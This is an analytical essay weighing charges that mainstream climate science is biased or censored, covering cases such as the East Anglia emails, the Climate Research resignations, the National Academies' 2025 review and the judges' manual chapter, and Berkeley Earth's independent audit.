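Suppose the research in journals is sound, and each voter follows whatever source they rely on with probability 0.8. Some voters rely on official sources and the rest on accurate news reports about the journals. While the agencies report the research accurately, every voter has a competence of 0.8. If the agencies stop reporting on the research, the voters who relied on them have to guess, and their competence drops to 0.5. If the agencies instead publish a misleading account, it drops to 0.2.

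| Share of voters who rely on official sources | Average competence if agencies fall silent | Average competence if agencies mislead |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.74 |
| 30% | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| 50% | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.59 | 0.38 |

In this example, withholding information is never enough to bring voters' average chance of being right below one half, so a very large electorate would still almost certainly be right. If more than half of voters rely on a misleading account, the average does fall below one half. Replacing a web page with a false one is therefore more dangerous than deleting it.

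Real electorates have less room for error, because other sources have already misled some voters. If 30% of voters rely on a news channel that denies the science, average competence starts at 0.62. It would then fall below one half if misleading official statements reached just over another 20% of voters, or if silence affected just over 40%.

Government control of research has probably not had such a large effect on whether voters believe people are warming the planet. NASA's scientists kept publishing. The UN's climate panel, the European Union's Copernicus service and Britain's Met Office publish their results openly, and American journalists report them. Voters who distrusted the administration probably discounted its statements, while many who trusted it had already heard the president call climate change a hoax. If a survey found a change in opinion, researchers would have trouble separating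 the effect of a deleted web page from that of the president's speeches.

The loss is probably greater on local questions. Voters deciding whether their county should pay for a sea wall need to know how high the water may rise there by 2060, and the UN panel doesn't write about individual counties. The copy of the fifth assessment will help for some years but will slowly go out of date. If the next assessment omits the hotter scenarios, voters may approve a wall that is too low, even though research showing the danger has been published in a journal.

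Other countries also depend on American measurements. The United States provides about half of the roughly 4,000 floats in Argo, an international network that measures ocean temperatures. If it stopped replacing them, other governments could eventually pay for new ones, but nobody could go back and take the measurements missed in between.

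## The charge that mainstream climate science is itself biased or censored

Some critics of mainstream climate science say it has the same faults as the oil companies and governments that tried to obscure it. In their view, public money rewards alarming results, journals reject dissenting papers and official reviews leave out inconvenient research. If they are right, a voter who trusts the scientific consensus is relying on research that has been selectively published and reported. The same tests should apply here as to companies and ministries. Did researchers overstate their evidence, and would people with power have treated a study differently if it had used the same methods but reached the opposite conclusion?

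### Public money and the pressure to agree

Richard Lindzen, a retired atmospheric physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Judith Curry, who used to run the earth sciences school at Georgia Tech, have made the most serious version of the case. Their combined argument has four premises:

1. Governments pay for most climate research.
2. They pay more when the climate looks alarming.
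3. Scientists therefore have a reason to choose topics and word conclusions in ways that sustain the alarm, and those who don't will find it harder to win grants and publish.
4. The IPCC, the UN's climate panel, was set up to reach a consensus, so its authors have a reason to play down disagreement. Others then cite the consensus as a reason to ignore dissenters.

The first three premises come mainly from Lindzen. In a 2006 newspaper article, he pointed out that US spending on climate research had grown from a few hundred million dollars a year before 1990 to $1.7 billion. In *Climate Science* (2008), he argued that once a subject becomes part of a political programme, the politically desired answer becomes the goal of research. Curry and her colleague Peter Webster developed the fourth in 2013.

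The charge doesn't require fraud or a conspiracy. The mechanism would be industrial selection, with a government instead of a company choosing whom to fund. Anyone who thinks companies can shift a field this way should take the charge seriously.

The first premise is true, but the second is only partly true, because uncertainty also attracts research money. George W. Bush's administration spent billions on climate science while emphasising how much remained unknown, and a government that considered the question settled might reasonably spend less on it.

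The comparison with industry weakens at the third premise. A drug company wants one particular answer, but some of the governments that have funded climate research, including Saudi Arabia's, Russia's and several American administrations, would have welcomed evidence that emissions were harmless. Public agencies also usually rely on other scientists to judge applications, so the concern becomes bias among colleagues rather than politicians. Colleagues may favour their own ideas, but that doesn't explain why they would favour alarm in so many countries.

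Dissenters have also had more success in getting funded and published than one would expect if the premise were true. US agencies funded much of Lindzen's research and the satellite temperature record that John Christy and Roy Spencer, two other well-known critics, have kept for decades. In 2001 a leading American journal published Lindzen's hypothesis that high clouds shrink as the planet warms and let more heat escape, like the iris of an eye. Other researchers tested it and mostly found a much weaker effect or none. In 2015 two mainstream climate modellers revived part of the idea and found that it modestly reduced the warming in their model.

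If public funding had favored alarming results, government and academic models should have forecast more warming than Exxon's, since the company had the opposite interest. On average, the two groups' forecasts were almost identical. This is close to a controlled comparison, though not a perfect one, because Exxon's scientists often worked with academics.

Curry's point about consensus is better. Negotiated agreement is weaker evidence than agreement people reached separately, just as a jury's vote means less if the jurors copied one another. The IPCC's approval of a statement therefore adds less evidence than the number of IPCC authors suggests. But those authors review papers that other people have already published, and much of the agreement existed before they met.

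### A flawed paper and five resignations

In January 2003 the journal *Climate Research* published a review by the astrophysicists Willie Soon and Sallie Baliunas. They surveyed more than 200 studies of tree rings, ice cores and other natural records and concluded that the twentieth century was probably not the warmest of the past thousand years. Soon's industry funding later became controversial.

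For each place, they looked for a period of at least 50 years between about 800 and 1300 that was unusually warm, wet or dry. This test is easy to pass. Suppose nothing special happened in the Middle Ages, and any 50-year period has a 10% chance of looking unusually warm. There are ten such periods in 500 years, so about 65% of places would have at least one. If unusually wet and unusually dry periods also count, each with a 10% chance, about 96% of places would pass. The warm periods also needn't have happened at the same time, so the count can't show that the planet as a whole was warm.

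Thirteen climate scientists published a rebuttal that July. Hans von Storch, who was about to become the journal's chief editor, wrote an editorial saying that its review process had failed. Otto Kinne, the publisher, wouldn't print it without the other editors' agreement, so von Storch resigned, and four more editors eventually followed. Kinne then conceded that the evidence in the paper didn't convincingly support its conclusions and that the journal should have asked for revisions.

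Dissenters cite the affair as intimidation. However, the journal never retracted the paper, anyone can still read it, and editors who resign over a failure of quality control aren't censoring anybody. The complaint is stronger against Michael Mann, a leading climate scientist who had emailed colleagues suggesting that they stop submitting papers to the journal or citing it. A boycott punishes every author in a journal for one editor's decision. It is impossible to know whether Mann would have proposed one over an equally poor paper that exaggerated warming.

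Soon and Baliunas seem to have been wrong about the science. In 2019 Raphael Neukom and colleagues found that the warmest period of the past 2,000 years fell in the twentieth century across more than 98% of the globe, and that earlier warm periods peaked at different times in different regions.

### The East Anglia emails

That email became public in November 2009, when somebody copied more than 1,000 messages from the University of East Anglia's Climatic Research Unit and put them online. The unit compiles one of the main global temperature records.

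In the most famous email, from 1999, the unit's director, Phil Jones, wrote that he had used a "trick" to "hide the decline". The decline was in some tree-ring data, which had stopped following thermometer readings after about 1960, not in measured temperatures. Jones had replaced that part of the data with thermometer readings in a graph for the cover of a World Meteorological Organization report. Researchers had discussed the problem in journals, but the cover didn't show that the tree rings had failed to register recent warming. This matters because they might have missed medieval warmth too. The graph therefore overstated the evidence, and by Reutlinger's definition it was biased.

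In 2004 Jones told Mann that he would keep two papers out of the next IPCC report, even if he had to redefine peer review. The finished report cited both. In 2008 Jones asked Mann to delete emails about the IPCC's work after someone requested them under freedom of information law. Britain's information commissioner found that Jones's university had mishandled such requests, but by then it was too late to prosecute.

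A parliamentary committee, a panel under the geologist Lord Oxburgh and a review led by the former civil servant Muir Russell all investigated in 2010. Oxburgh's panel found no deliberate malpractice but was surprised that researchers who relied so heavily on statistics hadn't worked more closely with statisticians. Russell's team didn't doubt the scientists' honesty, but it called the 1999 graph misleading and criticised a consistent lack of openness.

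Critics who call these inquiries a whitewash have one good piece of evidence, which is that Russell's team never asked Jones whether he had deleted the emails. But the team also tested the unit's temperature record without relying on anyone's word. It downloaded public weather station data, wrote its own program in less than two days and got much the same record.

Readers mostly saw a handful of damaging sentences from more than 1,000 emails, which is selective sharing. ExxonMobil complained that its internal documents were shared selectively too. In both cases, it is sensible to compare the private remarks with what the people concerned published. The two match fairly well for Exxon's scientists and the East Anglia unit, but not for Exxon's advertisements.

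### A report that stayed inside the building

In March 2009, Alan Carlin, an economist at the EPA, submitted a draft of nearly 100 pages that challenged the science behind the proposed endangerment finding. His manager, Al McGartland, declined to forward it. He wrote that the administration had decided to go ahead and that the comments "do not help the legal or policy case for this decision". He also told Carlin to stop working on climate change.

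The EPA said that Carlin wasn't a climate scientist and that nobody had assigned him the work, and critics soon found that parts of the draft closely followed sceptical websites. These would have been fair reasons to set the draft aside, but McGartland gave a different one in his email. A draft that supported the finding would presumably have helped the legal case and gone forward, so this was censorship by the test that counted against Philip Cooney and NASA's press office. The harm was small because the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market group, released the emails and the draft within months, and the comment period's documents and the underlying research were already public.

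### Two papers and two journals

In January 2022 Gianluca Alimonti and three other Italian scientists published a review of extreme weather in *The European Physical Journal Plus*. They accepted that heatwaves had increased but found few clear trends in other extremes, and concluded that a climate crisis was "not evident yet". The paper drew little attention until Australian news outlets publicised it that September. Climate scientists then told reporters that it used evidence selectively and relied on the IPCC's 2013 report when a newer one was available. After an investigation, the publisher reviewed and rejected an addendum from Alimonti and his colleagues. It retracted the paper in August 2023 because it concluded that the evidence didn't support the paper's conclusions, a decision the four scientists disagreed with.

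The political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. published correspondence about the case and argued that critics should have written a reply instead. He has a point, because journals normally retract papers for misconduct or serious error and leave disputes about emphasis to later papers. Some of the paper's statements about individual extremes, such as hurricanes, were also close to the IPCC's own. But its sweeping conclusion went well beyond the evidence, so some correction was reasonable. The complaint of a double standard is plausible but so far unproven. A fair test would be to take a sample of equally selective papers that exaggerate trends in extreme weather and count how many have been retracted.

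Patrick Brown's complaint is about what authors leave out of their papers before submitting them. In August 2023 he and seven colleagues published a paper in *Nature* estimating that warming had made extreme daily wildfire growth in California 25% more frequent. A week later he wrote in *The Free Press* that he had left out other important causes, such as forest management and people starting fires, because he thought top journals preferred a simple story about climate change.

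*Nature* publishes its reviewers' comments, and these count against part of Brown's account. Reviewers had raised the missing factors, and the authors had argued against including them. The journal's editor, Magdalena Skipper, said it had no preferred narrative and cited recent papers that didn't fit one, including a study that found marine heatwaves had little effect on most bottom-dwelling fish. Steven Davis, one of Brown's co-authors, said that a narrow focus often simply makes a problem manageable.

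Brown's experience shows that at least one successful scientist believed *Nature* would reject a broader paper, and acted on that belief. It can't show that the journal would have done so, because he never submitted one. His result was accurate as far as it went, but many accurate papers on warming and fires could still lead readers to underrate forest management, just as Coca-Cola's accurate research on exercise drew attention away from sugar. This is a problem of emphasis more than of truth, and it is probably the most important thing dissenters have got right about journals.

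### The National Academies' review

In August 2025, nine days after the EPA proposed to repeal the endangerment finding, the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering and Medicine announced that they would quickly review the evidence, though no government body had asked them to. They published the review on 17 September, in time for the public comment period.

James Comer (2026), the Republican chair of the House Oversight Committee, quotes internal emails in a letter of 28 August 2026 to the Academies' new leader, Neil Shubin. A funding request listed Congress and "the Courts" among the intended readers. Before the review began, the previous president, Marcia McNutt, had told a donor that the EPA was relying on "a very biased report from a handful of climate deniers". The donor agreed to support a report on "the continuing need for CO2 reduction", although the panel had not yet considered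 whether that need existed.

These emails are good evidence that McNutt expected a particular answer, though she didn't write the report. Another piece of Comer's evidence doesn't support his charge that the Academies had "predetermined the result". He says the press release announcing the review called the evidence of harm "beyond scientific dispute", but his footnote cites the press release of 17 September, by which time the panel had finished.

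Comer also found that the Academies had kept the climate scientist Inez Fung off the panel because of possible bias but then chose her to review its work. There may be a sensible explanation, since reviewers only advise, but the Academies have withheld the documents that would show it. They produced nearly 1,500 pages but refused to release minutes of closed meetings and staff discussions of conflicts of interest, claiming that deliberations are privileged and that the First Amendment protects them. The House Science Committee (2026) rejected both claims in a 16 July letter.

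In an earlier letter, dated 17 April, the House Science Committee (2026) objected that private donors to one of the funds behind the review "could have" influenced it. The committee identified an interest but did not show any influence. Its complaint about secrecy is stronger. Since 1997 the Academies have been exempt from most of the open-government law that the Energy Department broke with its Climate Working Group. It is awkward to condemn the working group for closed meetings and excuse the Academies because Congress exempted them.

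The two processes still differed. Legal Planet's *The National Academies School the Trump Administration on Gold Standard Science* (2025) notes that the Climate Working Group did not seek outside data or outside peer review before publishing. The Academies took public comments on their panel and had outsiders review its draft. Inside Climate News' *Fossil-Fuel Funded GOP Leaders Claim a Renowned Scientific Institution Has ‘Potential Conflicts of Interest’* reports that the panel included people from industry as well as universities.

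On the other hand, *Credible Climate Planning* points out that the Academies' report cited no contrarian research and mentioned the Energy Department's report only briefly, without discussing its content. That was a mistake, because readers would obviously ask about the rival report, and other scientists were already showing in detail how to answer it. But the committee letters don't identify a single scientific error in the Academies' report, and its main conclusion agrees with much larger assessments by people McNutt didn't appoint.

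### The judges' manual and the threat to funding

The dissenters have a stronger case over a different publication. In December 2025 the Academies and the Federal Judicial Center, which trains US judges, published a manual on scientific evidence with a new chapter on climate science. Pielke (2026), in *“Behind the Scenes” at the National Academies*, describes emails that the House Judiciary Committee released about who wrote the chapter. The Academies had first invited Michael Burger, a Columbia University lawyer who also works for a firm suing oil companies. Burger disclosed this, and in March 2023 the Center told him he shouldn't be an author. He kept helping "behind the scenes", as he put it. Pielke calculates that the sections on attributing extreme weather took more than 40% of their text from a 2020 article that Burger led.

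A footnote disclosed some of this, saying that the discussion was partly "excerpted from the authors' prior publications", as quoted in AEI's *Who Actually Wrote the Climate Manual for Federal Judges*. But it omitted that a lawyer with a stake in such cases had worked on the chapter after the centre had ruled him out. Anyone who objected when Soon left his funders out of his papers should object to this omission too.

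The chapter's named authors, Jessica Wentz and Radley Horton, reply in the Sabin Center's *Defense of Climate Science Reference Guide* (2026) that the statements critics attacked, such as those on ocean warming, came directly from the IPCC. Both sides can be right, because the chapter's basic climate science can be sound even if its treatment of legal responsibility, where Burger's clients had the most to gain, needs an independent author.

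The centre dropped the chapter early in 2026 after Republican attorneys general complained, but the Academies kept it online until August. By then, House Republicans had asked whether the government should cut off all federal funding to the Academies, and President Trump had ordered officials to examine the Academies' grants and contracts (Clark, 2026, *National Academies backtracks on disputed climate science chapter, will review process*). The National Academy of Sciences announced an independent review of how the chapter came about and took it down in the meantime, but said that the validity of climate science was not in question (*NAS to Conduct Process Review of Chapter in Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*, 2026).

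The review was justified, but removing the whole chapter before the review had finished is harder to defend, since a note about Burger's role would have warned readers without hiding anything. About 85% of the Academies' money comes from government sources, according to a letter of 21 April from the House Science Committee (2026). So Lindzen was right that a government can use its money to put pressure on scientific institutions, though in this instance the pressure was against the mainstream view.

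Individuals also came under pressure. The same letter questioned the independence of a separate Academies panel studying how far climate change worsens particular disasters, and complained that only four of the panel's 36 meetings had been public. *Inside the campaign to discredit a key climate science report* (Hiar, Clark and Harvey, 2026) found that an opposition research firm had sent at least nine records requests to panel members' universities, and that the scrutiny had led two of the 15 members to leave. The Academies' spokesman, William Kearney, responded that the panel was following normal procedures, including peer review. The panel published its report in July.

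### Thermometers, satellites and a sceptic's audit

If public funding and peer pressure had distorted the temperature record, researchers with other funding and motives should get a different result. Richard Muller, a Berkeley physicist who had criticised both Mann's work and the quality of weather stations, set out to check the record in 2010 with his Berkeley Earth project. Curry joined the team, and the largest private gift, $150,000, came from a foundation of Charles Koch. Anthony Watts, a blogger who had photographed badly placed American weather stations, promised to accept whatever the project found.

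Muller's team applied new statistical methods to records from tens of thousands of stations, many more than earlier groups had used. The team tested whether growing cities or badly placed stations could explain the warming, and found that they made little difference. The land had warmed by about 0.9°C since the 1950s, almost exactly as the existing records showed. In 2012 Muller called himself a converted sceptic and said that people had caused nearly all the warming. Watts rejected the results, and Curry declined to be an author of the paper on causes, which she thought went too far.

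Like Oostrom's comparison of the same drugs under different funders, this keeps the question the same and changes the funder. It doesn't remove every shared influence, because Berkeley Earth used many of the same thermometers as everyone else. Other measurements don't use them. In 2013 Gilbert Compo and colleagues reconstructed land temperatures from air pressure, sea temperatures and sea ice, without any land thermometers, and found very similar warming. Christy and Spencer's satellite record at first showed little warming. After other researchers found errors in it, it now shows about 0.16°C per decade since 1979, compared with roughly 0.2°C at the surface. Ocean floats, retreating glaciers and rising seas also indicate warming.

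A pressure group or funding agency could perhaps influence how one laboratory adjusts its thermometer readings. To produce this agreement, it would also have to shift the evidence from barometers, satellites and glaciers by similar amounts. The claim that bias created the warming trend therefore fails. These measurements don't show how much damage the warming will do.

### Which way the forecasts were wrong

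Scientists who wanted to cause alarm would tend to predict too much change. In 2013, Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues looked at past predictions and concluded that climate scientists more often predict too little. They call this "erring on the side of least drama", and suggest that scientists associate restraint with objectivity and fear being ridiculed for a false alarm more than for missing a danger. The table shows four of the best-known errors, two in each direction.

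| IPCC report | Forecast or model result | What happened | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Warming of 0.3°C per decade if emissions kept growing | About 0.2°C | Too alarming |
| 2001 | Seas rising by less than 2 mm a year after 1990 | 3.3 mm a year from 1993 to 2006 | Not alarming enough |
| 2007 | Models in which September Arctic sea ice shrank by 2.5% per decade from 1953 | 7.8% per decade up to 2006 | Not alarming enough |
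| 2007 | Himalayan glaciers might vanish by 2035 | The IPCC withdrew the claim in 2010 | Too alarming |

The 1990 forecast was too high partly because greenhouse gases grew more slowly than expected. The error about glaciers was less excusable, because the claim came from a campaign group's report and nobody had checked it properly. Some of the newest climate models projected warming that was too fast, so in 2021 the IPCC gave them less weight instead of simply averaging all the models.

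Brysse and colleagues didn't draw a random sample of predictions, and one coauthor, Oreskes, has a well-known position in this debate, so their study can't establish that scientists generally understate the problem. But it does cast doubt on the claim that they generally exaggerate it.

In 2007 the scientists writing the IPCC's report couldn't agree on how fast ice sheets might slide into the sea, so they left any speeding up of the ice out of their main forecast of 18 to 59 centimetres of sea level rise by the 2090s. Seeking agreement did distort the result, as Curry's fourth premise holds, but it unexpectedly made the forecast more reassuring. A statement that everyone can accept tends to leave out both high and low extremes.

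### When dissent does harm

Even bad dissent might be useful if answering it keeps scientists alert. The philosopher Helen Longino argues that a community's beliefs become objective by surviving criticism from many points of view. In *Identifying Difference, Engaging Dissent*, King, Morgan-Olsen and Wong list the four conditions she thinks criticism needs: public places to make it, a willingness to change in response, shared standards, and equality of intellectual authority. These conditions apply to both sides. The Academies responded poorly to criticism when they ignored the Energy Department's report, and so did Watts when he rejected the audit he had promised to accept.

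Justin Biddle and Anna Leuschner argued in 2015 that some dissent slows science down. On their account, dissent from a hypothesis is harmful if it meets four conditions together:

1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis would probably have severe consequences.
2. The dissenting research breaks established standards.
3. It guards producers against the risk of needless regulation at the expense of the public's safety.
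4. Those two risks fall largely on different people.

Soon and Baliunas's paper plausibly meets all four. Biddle and Leuschner think such work does harm by forcing scientists to keep answering the same weak objections and by exposing them to attacks that make them avoid certain subjects. The East Anglia unit, for example, received about 60 information requests within a few days in July 2009, many coordinated through a blog.

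Inmaculada de Melo-Martín and Kristen Intemann doubt that anyone can reliably identify harmful dissent, and they worry that trying to will discourage useful dissent. People disagree about which consequences are severe and how to weigh them, and the dispute over bisphenol A showed that they also disagree about whose standards count. They argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that focusing on dissenters distracts from why people distrust scientists and from disagreements about values that no study could settle.

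Biddle and Leuschner's first and third conditions raise a further problem. If two papers break the same standard equally badly, but one is too reassuring about the climate and the other too alarming, only the reassuring one can meet all four conditions. That paper may indeed be the more damaging one, but an editor who used the conditions to decide what to publish would treat papers differently because of their conclusions. Identifying harmful dissent doesn't commit anyone to suppressing it, and de Melo-Martín and Intemann's caution on this point seems right. Editors can reject both papers for the bad methods that the second condition covers. Universities can protect staff from harassment and publish their data, so that critics have fewer reasons to request it.

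King and colleagues describe another way such arguments go wrong. In "misidentified dissent", people frame a dispute as one kind of disagreement when it is really another. The fight over the endangerment finding is a good example, because the EPA first disputed the science but ended up arguing about what Congress had authorised. Someone who objects to the cost of regulation, or to an agency's power, does not need to show that climatologists are biased.

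### What an accusation of bias is worth

An accusation of bias is evidence of bias only if the accuser would have been less likely to make it against sound work. Comer called the National Academies' review a "blatant partisan act" before its release, according to E&E News' *National Academies backstops endangerment finding, risking feud with Trump*. Pielke accused the panel on extreme weather of "stealth advocacy" on the day of its first meeting, according to *New climate report adds fuel billion dollar legal fight*. They may have had reasons to distrust the people involved, but neither could have been responding to the reports' contents.

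Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a report is seriously biased. Its opponents dislike the conclusion, so they would call it biased 95% of the time if it were biased and 90% of the time if it were sound. Their accusation should raise the reader's estimate to only 21%. If the reader mistakes them for neutral auditors, who would make the accusation 80% of the time if the report were biased and 10% of the time if it were sound, the estimate will rise to 67%. In its July letter, the House Science Committee invites this mistake by treating unanswered questions as evidence of fault. It urges the public to be cautious about the Academies' findings until the committee has all the documents it wants.

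Supporters of the mainstream view can make the same mistake. Some environmental commentators distrusted Berkeley Earth in advance because of its Koch funding, and anyone who dismissed it for that reason ignored one of the best confirmations of the temperature record. A charge deserves much more weight, regardless of who makes it, when it names a checkable fault, such as a graph that switches from tree rings to thermometers or a lawyer's hidden role in a chapter.

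Accusations can also do damage without persuading anyone that the dissenters are right. A voter who decides that all climate research is equally corrupt can only guess, just as they would if the government had deleted the research.
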